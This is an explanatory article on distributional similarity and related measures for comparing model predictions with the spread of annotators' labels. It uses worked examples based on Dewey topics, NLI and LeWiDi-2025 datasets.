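# Distributional similarity: scoring models against annotator disagreement, and why scores fall as labels become finer

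## What is a model asked to match when annotators disagree?

Distributional similarity measures how closely a model's answers match those of a group of annotators, people who each give the same sentences or images a label, such as a topic or an emotion, from a fixed set. Researchers train models on some of these labels and test them against labels they have held back. Annotators often disagree, so researchers must decide what counts as a good answer. Distributional similarity uses the full distribution of the annotators' labels as the target. The score is the share of probability that this distribution and the model's have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It tends to fall as the set of labels becomes finer, and a worse model is only one of several possible reasons.

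### From votes to a distribution

Suppose three annotators read this invented sentence, "The widow felt safer in the black that custom required, though her dressmaker cut the sleeves to the new fashion." Each has to choose its main topic from the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many libraries use to shelve their books. One picks psychology because the clothes affect a mood, another picks social sciences, which in Dewey include customs, and the third picks arts, which include fashion design. None of them has misread the sentence. OCLC, which publishes the system, uses clothing in its *Introduction to the Dewey Decimal Classification* as an example of a subject that belongs in several classes, and it gives these three.

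Each of the three labels has a third of the votes, and the other seven main classes have none. These shares are the sentence's label distribution, also called a soft label. If two annotators had picked arts and one social sciences, the distribution would be two thirds arts and one third social sciences. Three annotators can only produce shares in steps of a third, so their votes only roughly show what a very large group would say.

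Real annotators disagree in much the same way. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) studies how people label the unstated link between two neighbouring passages. In one extract from a novel, the narrator fails final exams after a period of anguish, and by the summer of 1993 has left the Côte d'Azur for Paris. Two annotators read the link as one event following another, and a third read it as cause and effect. Yung and colleagues consider both readings justifiable.

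The human distribution depends on how annotators' answers are counted. One vote per person is the simplest method, but there are others. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed annotators images of digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Under one of their two counting rules, someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 gives half a vote to each. The other rule gives "unsure" half the weight of "yes", so 4 gets two thirds of the vote and 9 gets one third.

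### The majority label and what it discards

The older practice, still common, is to keep only the label with the most votes. This assumes that every item has one true answer and that votes for other labels are mistakes. When this is true, the practice works well because scattered mistakes tend to be outvoted. Scoring is also simple, since accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the majority label.

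A majority vote discards the margin and the minority labels. A sentence with three votes for arts and a sentence with two get the same label, so later users of the dataset can't tell them apart. The widow sentence has no majority, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), a study of topic labels with three annotators per sentence, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues broke ties by taking whichever label came first in the list.

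In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that reflect plausible readings or judgements. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that two views cannot both hold. Assuming a single true label is fair when annotators are asked whether an image contains a bird, but much less so when they are asked whether a comment is toxic. Plank argues that this variation is lost throughout the whole process, because a dataset with one label per item pushes models towards one preferred output, and accuracy then counts that output as success. Plank's remedy includes soft evaluation, which compares the model's output with the human distribution, alongside the usual hard evaluation against a single label. In 2022 most papers that proposed ways of learning from disagreement still scored their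 models against single labels.

Plank cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation between annotators in at least 20% of their data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) adds indirect evidence from 13 language models, which disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided human coders than on texts that had not. Tired or careless coders alone would not explain why the same texts also divided the models, so something in the texts or the coding instructions must contribute. However, this evidence cannot separate texts with two good readings from texts that are merely hard.

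### Some of the disagreement is error

Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same distribution of votes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* with two people who judge whether remarks are offensive. One always answers yes to "You're being ridiculous" and the other always answers no, because they have different standards for what is offensive. Both waver on "Oh, that's just perfect" because the answer depends on context they lack. They disagree on "Whatever you say, boss" because one of them habitually misses sarcasm, though both consider it offensive. On a fourth remark, one of them makes a mistake and answers differently the next time. In the first round, the votes on all four remarks split one to one, so the distributions are identical. A model that reproduces this distribution is matching a difference of judgement on one remark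 and a lapse of attention on another.

Distinguishing annotation error from real variation takes a second round of judgments. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added one for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. A month or more later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. One item paired a price for newspaper preprints "as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen "follows", one "contradicts" and two "neither". The first two later rejected their own explanations, which changed the distribution from a quarter, a quarter and a half to a unanimous "neither". However, two annotators other than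 the one who had chosen "contradicts" still accepted the explanation for it, so the line between error and variation was not clean even for this item.

Annotators rejected at least one of their own labels in this way on 37.6% of the items. That rate is probably higher than usual, because the items came from a collection in which earlier annotators had already disagreed. The check removed only some of the variation, lowering the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50.

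Other estimates put error lower. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) analyzes two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Yung and colleagues checked 300 labels by hand, three for each of 100 passages. They could find no justification for 11% of the labels and attributed another 31% to ambiguity in the passages. These figures use different definitions of error, and those from Yung and colleagues depend on the researchers' own reading. Still, they suggest that error accounts for a minority of disagreement, though enough to matter, and that its share varies with the task. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) takes the cautious position of not classifying label variation as signal or noise in advance.

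### Coarse labels, fine labels and agreement

Label granularity is how finely a set of labels divides material. The Dewey Decimal system, for example, has ten main classes, each split into ten divisions, which are each split into ten sections, so the same books can be sorted under 10, 100 or 1,000 labels. Class 500 is science, and within it 510 is mathematics, 520 is astronomy and 530 is physics.

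These labels are nested. Every fine label belongs to exactly one coarse label, so a vote for astronomy is also a vote for science. Suppose two annotators file a sentence about a comet's orbit under astronomy and a third files it under physics. They split two to one on the fine labels, but all three agree on the coarse label, science. Combining votes this way can remove disagreement but never create it, so the same votes always show at least as much raw agreement on the coarse labels as on the fine ones. On the widow sentence, however, people disagree even about the coarse label. Barrett and colleagues instructed annotators to choose a fine topic that belonged to the coarse topic, and allowed them to repeat the coarse topic if they found no suitable fine one.

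Raw agreement can mislead because people who guess will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Suppose two annotators label sentences at random without reading them, choosing "no topic" 90% of the time and "science" 10% of the time. They can expect to agree on 82% of the sentences. If two careful annotators use the labels in the same proportions and agree on 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, so their kappa is 0.5.

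In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders reached a kappa of 0.92 on whether a text described people singing in synchrony, but only about 0.25 on whether it described generic synchronous movement. Kappa drops when one label dominates because chance agreement is then high. For that reason, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where most labels were "correct", reports an adjusted kappa alongside the ordinary one. Kappa also describes a whole collection of items, not the label distribution of a single item.

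### Getting a distribution out of a model

Researchers get the human distribution by counting annotators' labels, but they can get the model's distribution in several ways, and which one they choose can change the result a good deal.

A classifier, a model trained to choose among a fixed set of labels, produces a probability for every label. If its training data held only majority labels, however, those probabilities reflect its confidence in the majority label and may not match the annotators' vote shares. Yung and colleagues found that such a classifier matched human distributions less closely than one trained on the vote shares. Language models also assign a probability to each option, through its letter or number as the next piece of text. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested these probabilities with a biased coin.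 Even though the prompt stated the bias, the models' probabilities for "heads" were far from it.

Another method is to put the same question to a language model many times and count the answers. The model may return the same answer nearly every time, and using only a few answers adds sampling error. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which repeated requests to name one travel destination produced very few places, while a single request for percentages produced 34 or 35. A wide spread does not necessarily match the spread of human answers. Meister and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model writes out 30 answers in one reply, and on the coin test this came much closer to the true bias than the probabilities did.

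Researchers can also ask the model to state what percentage of annotators would choose each label. The model then describes a group of annotators instead of answering as one of them, and its description may be wrong or stereotyped. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated percentages with repeated sampling across 120 settings, on tasks such as detecting hate speech. On randomly drawn items, the stated percentages were closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of the comparisons. However, in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), next-word probabilities gave the closest match in 10 of 24 settings with smaller models, once the researchers had recalibrated them.

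The remaining method gives the model one output per annotator and then combines the outputs. It needs records of who assigned which label, and it can fail when an annotator's habits are inconsistent. Some annotators in Yung and colleagues' study chose "no relation" when a passage was too hard to interpret, and the model predicted that label too rarely.

### Three different goals

Predicting the majority label, predicting the group's distribution and predicting what a named annotator will answer are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. In the earlier example, arts received two votes and social sciences received one. A model that gives arts 100% has the right majority label but overstates arts by 33 percentage points. A model that gives arts 45% and social sciences 55% has the wrong majority label but understates arts by 22 points. The first model therefore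 scores higher on accuracy but lower on a comparison of distributions.

The comparison by Ni and colleagues shows this conflict. The model's stated percentages reproduced disagreement better than repeated sampling did, but they were better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3% of cases. Choosing a method by its accuracy would therefore usually have meant choosing the one that was worse at reproducing disagreement.

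Predicting a named annotator's answer requires even more, because the model has to attribute the dissenting vote to the right person. Yung and colleagues tested several kinds of model on all three tasks. With 17 labels, a model that learned a profile of each annotator was best at predicting individual answers, while a model trained on vote shares did better on both the majority label and the distribution. Distributional similarity measures only how well a model matches the group, so a model that predicts each annotator separately can swap two annotators' answers and its combined distribution can still score a perfect 1.

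## How is distributional similarity calculated, and what does a score mean?

Barrett and colleagues proposed distributional similarity in their study of topic labels. The calculation takes one item at a time. For each label, find the difference between the annotators' share and the model's probability, ignoring any minus sign. Then add up the differences, halve the total and subtract it from 1:

similarity = 1 − ½ × Σ |xₗ − yₗ|

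Here xₗ is the share of annotators who chose label l, yₗ is the model's probability for that label, and Σ sums over all the labels. A dataset's score is the average of its items' scores, with every item counting equally.

### A worked example

The sentence from the earlier example received two votes for arts and one for social sciences. A model gives arts 50%, social sciences 30% and psychology 20%.

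| Label | Annotators | Model | Difference | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Social sciences | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.3 |
| Psychology | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Half of 0.4 is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. We halve the sum of the differences because it counts misplaced probability twice. Here, the model puts 20 percentage points too many on psychology, and those same 20 points are missing from arts and social sciences. The model would have to move 20% of its probability to match the annotators exactly.

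Adding up the smaller of the two values for each label, as in the last column, also gives 0.80. The two methods always agree because the difference between two numbers equals their sum minus twice the smaller one. Each distribution sums to 1, so the differences across all labels add up to 2 minus twice the total of the smaller values. Halving that and subtracting it from 1 leaves the total of the smaller values, which is the probability that the two distributions share.

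Both methods assume that each set of values sums to 1. Two of the models in Barrett and colleagues' study predict each label's value separately, so the values may not sum to 1. If such a model gave 0.667 to both arts and social sciences, the formula would give 0.83, but adding the smaller values would give a perfect 1. After the model's values are rescaled to 0.5 each, both methods give 0.83.

### Reading a score of 0.80

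A score of 0.80 measures how closely the model's distribution of labels matches the annotators', not how often the model is right. A label drawn at random from the model's distribution agrees with the label of one of the three annotators, also chosen at random, only 43% of the time. Even if the two distributions matched perfectly, this figure would be only 56%, because the annotators disagree among themselves. A perfect score also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Barrett and colleagues point out that their human topic labels are not a gold standard, and that they wanted to find out how easily a model can learn human judgements.

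Different errors can also produce the same score. The model in the table scores 0.80 and gives a fifth of its probability to a label that nobody chose. A model that gives arts 87% and social sciences 13% also scores 0.80, but its error is overconfidence in the majority label. A model that gives arts 47% and social sciences 53% gets the same score with the wrong majority label.

The missing 0.20 is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is also the largest gap between them in the probability of any set of labels. For arts alone, the annotators' share is 67% and the model's is 50%, a gap of 17 points. For arts and social sciences together, the shares are 100% and 80%, a gap of 20 points, and no other set has a larger one. The largest gap comes from grouping all the labels to which the model gives too little probability, because those shortfalls add up to the probability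 the model would have to move to match the annotators.

This means that a model with a score of 0.80 on a sentence can't be wrong by more than 20 percentage points about the share of annotators who would choose a label from any given set. For example, suppose a librarian wants to know what share would file the sentence under either arts or psychology. If the model's answer is 70% and the true figure is 67%, the error is 3 points, which is within that limit.

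### The same quantity under other names

Papers report this quantity under several names, and some leave out the halving. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) calls the total variation distance for one item DistCE, short for Human Distribution Calibration Error. Distributional similarity is 1 minus DistCE. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same halved sum and calls it total variation distance.

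Baan and colleagues wanted to replace the usual test of calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers commonly count an answer as right when it matches the majority label, but Baan and colleagues showed that this doesn't work when annotators disagree. An ideal classifier that outputs the annotators' own vote shares always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever annotators disagree. The usual test counts this gap as an error. On natural language inference items with 100 annotators each, the ideal classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Its DistCE was 0, which is a distributional similarity of 1.

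The Manhattan distance is the sum of the differences without the halving, so it runs from 0 to 2. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one team in a competition on learning from disagreement, defines it this way. The organisers' overview, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), lists its average over items among the competition's main measures, alongside another measure for ordered scales. For one dataset in which annotators could give an item several labels, the competition instead calculated a distance for each label and averaged them, and halving that average does not give the item's distributional similarity.

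*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) reports both the Manhattan distance and DistCE, which is half the Manhattan distance. In one test, the Manhattan distance is 0.72 and DistCE is 0.36, so the distributional similarity is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Subtracting the Manhattan distance without halving it would give 0.28.

Some "soft" versions of familiar scores also reduce to distributional similarity. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that their soft micro F1 score was one of the best measures for data on which annotators disagree. Ordinary micro F1 is twice the number of labels a model gets right, divided by the number it assigned plus the number it should have assigned. A soft version can count shared probability instead of right answers. If the model's probabilities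 and the annotators' probabilities each sum to 1 for every item, both numbers in the divisor equal the number of items, and the score is the average distributional similarity. Soft accuracy is the same quantity if it averages shared probability across items. Soft micro F1 does not always equal distributional similarity when annotators can choose several labels for one item.

### Models that give only one label

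Many models output a single label with no probabilities. Researchers can still score them by giving that label a probability of 1, as Barrett and colleagues did with their majority-label model. The model's distribution can then overlap with the annotators' only on that label, so the score is the share of annotators who chose it. If two of three annotators chose it, for example, the score is 0.667. The average score over a dataset is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the model.

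A one-label model can therefore score well without predicting any disagreement. For example, if annotators are unanimous on 80 of 100 sentences and split two to one on the other 20, a model that always names the majority label averages 0.93. A second model gives the majority label 80% on every sentence and puts the other 20% on the most plausible alternative, which is the minority label wherever there is one. This model scores higher on the 20 divided sentences, 0.87 against 0.67, but it averages only 0.81 because it scores lower on the 80 unanimous ones.

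Pavlovic and Poesio's results fit this pattern. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, ten times per text whether the text was offensive or abusive. They also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so it behaves much like a one-label model. Its distributional similarity was 0.92 on the dataset where annotators fully agreed on 86% of items, 0.87 where they fully agreed on 69%, and 0.74 where they fully agreed on 42%. The datasets also differ in their texts and number of annotators, and each test used only 101 items, so agreement may not explain the whole difference.

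Raising the temperature to its maximum helped most on the dataset with the most disagreement, where the score rose from 0.74 to 0.78. On the dataset with the most agreement, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.90. Asking GPT-3.5 to state the distribution directly did worse than repeated sampling on all three datasets, with scores of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.64. In most of Ni and colleagues' comparisons, however, stated percentages beat repeated sampling. Pavlovic and Poesio attribute the advantage of sampling mainly to items on which all annotators agreed, so the results may conflict partly because the datasets contain different proportions of these items.

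Having few annotators can favour one-label models even more. Baan and colleagues say one advantage of DistCE is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This is true when the target is a very large group's distribution, but it can fail when the target is a handful of votes. Suppose 80% of a large group would choose arts and 20% social sciences, but only one person labels each sentence. A model that reports those percentages then averages 0.68, while a model that gives arts 100% averages 0.80.

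### What the score leaves out

An average score can hide large differences between items. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which here made all of a trained classifier's probabilities less extreme by the same factor. This cut the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but raised average distributional similarity only from 0.74 to 0.78. It left fewer very poor matches, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. Anyone using the model's output for individual sentences would need to see the spread of scores as well as the average.

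The score also doesn't depend on what the labels mean. If all three annotators choose astronomy, a model that assigns 100% to physics scores 0, and so does a model that assigns 100% to religion, though most people would call physics the smaller mistake. Measures for ordered scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5, account for the distance between labels, but topics have no order.

The score also doesn't reflect which annotators gave which labels. Baan and colleagues warn that one set of votes may combine groups with different views, and that the pooled distribution may then represent none of them. If every annotator in one group calls a remark offensive and every annotator in a second group of equal size does not, a model that predicts an even split scores 1, even though its prediction doesn't show that the groups disagree with each other or that each is unanimous.

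A different set of annotators can also produce a different target. Chen and colleagues compared four natural language inference datasets that shared 15 items but were labelled by different people. Only 2.2% of the comparisons between pairs of datasets gave identical label distributions, though 43.3% ranked the labels in the same order. Some of the mismatch arises because one dataset had four annotators per item and another had five, and shares in quarters can equal shares in fifths only when everyone agrees. The 2.2% therefore exaggerates the effect of choosing different people, but it does show that a score describes a match with one particular set of votes.

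### Comparing items or whole datasets

The score is an average over separate items, so an error on one item can't cancel an error on another. Suppose all annotators file one sentence under arts and another under science, and the model swaps the two labels. It scores 0 on both sentences, so its average is 0. Applying the same formula to the label frequencies across both sentences would give a perfect 1, because the annotators and the model each used arts half the time and science half the time. Pooling items in this way can raise the similarity above the average for the separate items, but never lower it.

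*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators' votes on each passage from a speech with the votes of three language models. The ten labels covered four kinds of solidarity with migrants, four kinds of opposition to it, mixed passages and passages with neither. The distributional similarity was 0.51, and it fell to 0.25 when the researchers shuffled the models' predictions across passages. Shuffling doesn't change how often each label appears overall, so a dataset-wide comparison would have shown no difference.

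Kostikova and colleagues also wanted to know how the share of each label changed between decades. Mistakes on single passages matter less for this purpose if they cancel out. gpt-oss-120B was better than Llama-4-Scout at matching the majority label of individual passages, but worse at estimating the ten labels' shares per decade, with a typical error of 9.8 percentage points compared with 6.5 for Llama-4-Scout.

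Many of the models' errors did not cancel out because they pointed in the same direction. The models chose "none" too often, especially for older speeches, whose speakers expressed their attitudes less openly. Combining the three models' votes helped little because they tended to fail on the same passages. Their combined estimate of the share of "none" labels was typically off by 12.4 points. Kostikova and colleagues reduced this error to 4.4 points with a statistical correction that used human labels for about a fifth of the passages.

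## What other measures compare a model with a spread of human labels?

Distributional similarity can give the same score to very different mistakes, but other measures distinguish between them. The sentence from the worked example had two votes for arts and one for social sciences. Models A, B and C are the three that scored 0.80 on it, and model D always answers arts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
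|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 50% | 87% | 47% | 100% |
| Social sciences | 30% | 13% | 53% | 0% |
| Psychology | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distributional similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.04 | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.12 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
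| Euclidean distance | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Higher scores are better for distributional similarity, and lower scores are better for every measure below it. Model A ranks last among the three tied models on the four measures that use logarithms and first on the two that use squares.

### Cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Cross-entropy charges the model for each vote according to the probability it gave to that vote's label:

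cross-entropy = −Σ xₗ log₂ yₗ

As before, xₗ is the annotators' share for label l and yₗ is the model's probability. The penalty for a vote is 0 if the model gave the chosen label a probability of 1. It rises by 1 each time that probability halves, so it is 1 at one half and 2 at one quarter. Model A's penalty is 1 for each of the two arts votes and 1.74 for the social sciences vote, for an average of 1.25.

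The score is infinite if any annotator chooses a label to which the model gave probability 0. Model D gave social sciences no probability and one annotator chose it, so D's average over a dataset is infinite however well it does on the other sentences. Software usually avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny constant, but then the constant determines the score. D gets 6.6 if the constant is a millionth and 13.3 if it is a trillionth.

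Cross-entropy also doesn't fall to 0 for a perfect match. A model that copied the annotators' shares exactly would still score 0.92 on this sentence, which is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how divided they are. Entropy is 0 when annotators are unanimous and 1.58 when three annotators choose three different labels. A cross-entropy of 1.25 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the annotators disagreed.

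The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, subtracts this entropy, so a perfect match scores 0:

KL(x, y) = Σ xₗ log₂(xₗ / yₗ)

For model A, this is 1.25 − 0.92 = 0.33. The entropy depends only on the annotators, so the two measures always rank models in the same order on the same data.

KL divergence depends on ratios, so it gives B and C different scores even though both misplace 20 percentage points. B gives social sciences 13% where the annotators gave it 33%, too little by a factor of 2.5, while C underestimates arts by a factor of only 1.4. The score also depends on the order of the two distributions: swapping them in the formula gives model D a score of 0.58 and makes model A's score infinite, because A assigns probability to a label that no annotator chose.

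This treatment of zeros can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of 100 sentences, the one-label model beat the hedging model on distributional similarity, but its average KL divergence is infinite, while the hedging model's is 0.27.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(x + y):

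Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(x, m) + ½ KL(y, m)

The average of the two distributions is above zero wherever either one is, so no vote can make the result infinite. The order of the distributions doesn't matter. The result ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, or from 0 to 0.69 with the natural logarithms some papers use. Labels that appear in only one distribution add the most to it. Psychology alone accounts for 0.10 of model A's 0.11.

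The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Papers report either one, and JSD can stand for either, so readers have to check the formula. Model A has a divergence of 0.11 and a distance of 0.33, so a reader who mistook the distance for the divergence would overstate the divergence threefold. Squaring the distance gives the divergence for a single item, but squaring a dataset's average distance doesn't give its average divergence. For example, two items with divergences of 0 and 0.36 have an average divergence of 0.18, but their average distance is 0.30, which squares to 0.09.

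Kurniawan and colleagues proved that distributional similarity is never higher than 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20% and 80%, distributional similarity is 0.70 but 1 minus the divergence is 0.93. They consider the higher score potentially misleading because it looks almost perfect. Over whole datasets, the two measures mostly move together, and their correlation was always above 0.9 in simulations with 10 and 100 labels. However, the simulated models' outputs were random and unrelated to the annotators' votes, so the correlation might differ for real models.

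### Euclidean distance and the soft Brier score

These two measures square the differences before adding them up:

Euclidean distance = √ Σ (xₗ − yₗ)²

soft Brier score = Σ (xₗ − yₗ)²

Squaring the errors gives most weight to large errors on single labels. Model A is off by 17, 3 and 20 percentage points, while B and C are each off by 20 points on two labels, so A scores best. Squaring also penalizes an error less when it is spread over many labels, which matters when a fine label set replaces a coarse one.

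On a single item, the soft Brier score is the square of the Euclidean distance, so the two measures always agree on which model is closer. Their averages over several items can disagree. A model with Euclidean distances of 0.4 and 0 on two items averages 0.20, which is better than a model with 0.25 on both. But the first model's average soft Brier score is 0.08, which is worse than the second model's 0.0625.

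The soft Brier score has an advantage over distributional similarity when few people label each item. In the earlier example with one vote per sentence, the model that always answers "arts" did better on distributional similarity than the one that reports the true 80–20 split. The soft Brier score and cross-entropy both reverse that ranking. On the soft Brier score, where lower is better, the model that reports the split gets 0.32 and the other gets 0.40.

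The ordinary Brier score compares the model with the majority label instead of the vote shares. A model that matches a two-to-one split exactly has a soft Brier score of 0 but an ordinary one of 0.22. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports an ordinary score of 0.83 for its proposed method and 0.77 for a simpler one, and attributes the worse score to predictions that stay close to the annotators' spread. A paper that reports a "Brier score" on data with disagreement therefore needs to say which target it used.

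### Wasserstein distance for ordered scales

All the measures so far treat every wrong label as equally wrong, which loses information on a rating scale. If all annotators rate something 4 out of 5, a model that answers 5 and a model that answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum.

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, accounts for how far apart the labels are. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The two models have distances of 1 and 3, because one needs all its probability moved from 5 to 4 and the other from 1 to 4.

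On a scale with equal steps, the distance is the sum, over every point on the scale, of the absolute difference between two running totals: the share of annotators at or below that point and the model's probability at or below it. In one example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, four annotators rated from 1 to 6 how sarcastic it is to answer "hi" when someone called Steve says "hi!". Two chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3, so their running totals are 0.5, 0.75 and then 1 for the remaining points. A model that puts all its probability on 2 has running totals of 0 and then 1, so its distance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A model that puts it all on 6 has a distance of 4.25.

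This treats every step on the scale as equally large, though the difference between 1 and 2 may matter more to a reader of sarcasm than the difference between 5 and 6. The largest possible distance also depends on the length of the scale. In the LeWiDi-2025 competition, the best entries had distances of 0.746 on a scale from 1 to 6 and 0.983 on a scale from −5 to 5. The first distance is smaller, but it is 15% of the maximum for its scale, while the second is 10%.

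With just two labels one step apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance and is half the Manhattan distance. Ruiz and colleagues call the Wasserstein and Manhattan distances exactly equivalent in this case, which is true only up to that factor of two. They report a Manhattan distance of 0.26 for a simple baseline on the training set of an irony dataset, while the competition's leaderboard lists 0.518 for the same baseline on the test set. The two sets contain different items, but a missing factor of two would explain nearly all of the gap.

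### Knowing where people disagree

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is uncertain where people disagree. That may be enough for someone who wants to send contested items to more annotators. It is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the annotators' votes and the entropy of the model's probabilities. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together in a straight line, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Variance correlation uses variance instead of entropy. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is the share of "yes" times the share of "no".

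Neither measure depends on which label gets the probability. Suppose 100%, 90% and 80% of annotators call three remarks offensive, and a model predicts 0%, 10% and 20%. The model favors the label most annotators rejected each time, and its average distributional similarity is 0.20. But both correlations are 1, because its entropies and variances are identical to the annotators'.

A model can also score high on distributional similarity and low on both correlations. Suppose annotators split 80–20 between arts and social sciences on half of the sentences in a dataset and 70–30 on the other half, and the model predicts 70–30 on the first half and 80–20 on the second. Distributional similarity is 0.90 on every sentence, but both correlations are −1. If the model were equally uncertain about every sentence, the correlations would be undefined, because its uncertainty would not vary.

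In the simulations by Kurniawan and colleagues, entropy correlation was nearly unrelated to every other measure. They also compared the measures with the preferences of practising lawyers. Each lawyer read an account of a legal problem from a member of the public, then saw two charts, in random order, of the areas of law it might involve. One chart showed other lawyers' votes and the other showed a model's prediction, and the lawyer chose the one they thought more accurate. How often lawyers chose a model's chart correlated at 0.69 with the model's Jensen-Shannon score, 0.61 with its soft micro F1, 0.44 with its ordinary micro F1 and −0.20 with its entropy correlation. Only the first two correlations were statistically significant.

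The result for entropy correlation is unsurprising, since lawyers care which area of law a problem belongs to. The study doesn't show which of the other measures is best. It used one dataset, and soft micro F1 was not the same as distributional similarity there because lawyers could choose several areas per problem.

The soft Brier score can show both kinds of success at once. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) splits it into three parts:

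soft Brier score = calibration error − resolution + human variation

For each label, the method groups items to which the model gave similar probabilities. Calibration error is the gap between the model's average probability in a group and the average share of annotators who chose the label. Resolution measures how much that average share differs between groups, so it is high when the model separates items with high shares from items with low ones. The last part is how much the annotators' shares vary between items, which does not depend on the model. A model that gives every item the dataset's average distribution has no calibration error, but it also has no resolution.

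### What LeWiDi-2025 chose

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict annotators' votes on shared datasets. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the third edition, in 2025. One task was to predict the distribution of votes on each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. For the distribution task, the organisers chose a measure to suit each dataset's labels.

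| Dataset | What annotators judged | Labels | Items | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | Wasserstein |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic | Yes or no | 18,778 | Manhattan |
| Paraphrase Detection | How far two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | Wasserstein |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Follows, contradicts, neither | 500 | Manhattan, averaged over labels |

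Earlier editions of the LeWiDi competition used cross-entropy. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the organisers dropped it because of *Soft Metrics for Evaluation with Disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024), which found that cross-entropy behaves in several counterintuitive ways and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit data with two labels better. Five of that paper's eight authors also helped to organise the 2025 competition.

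They also warned that the measures they examined are limited in how fair a comparison they give when there are more than two labels. The table of models A to D shows one difficulty. With two labels, an error on one label always comes with an equal error on the other, so the Manhattan and Euclidean distances are proportional and always rank models the same way. With three labels, models A, B and C tie on Manhattan distance, but A is closest by Euclidean distance. The choice of measure can therefore change the ranking once there are three labels, and studies of label granularity use many more.

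The organisers largely avoided this problem. Two of their datasets have ordered labels, one has only two labels, and they scored VariErr NLI as three separate yes-or-no questions. They did not test the Manhattan distance on a long list of unordered topics. For VariErr NLI, they also used the first round of labels, including some that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, so a model must reproduce those errors to get a perfect score.

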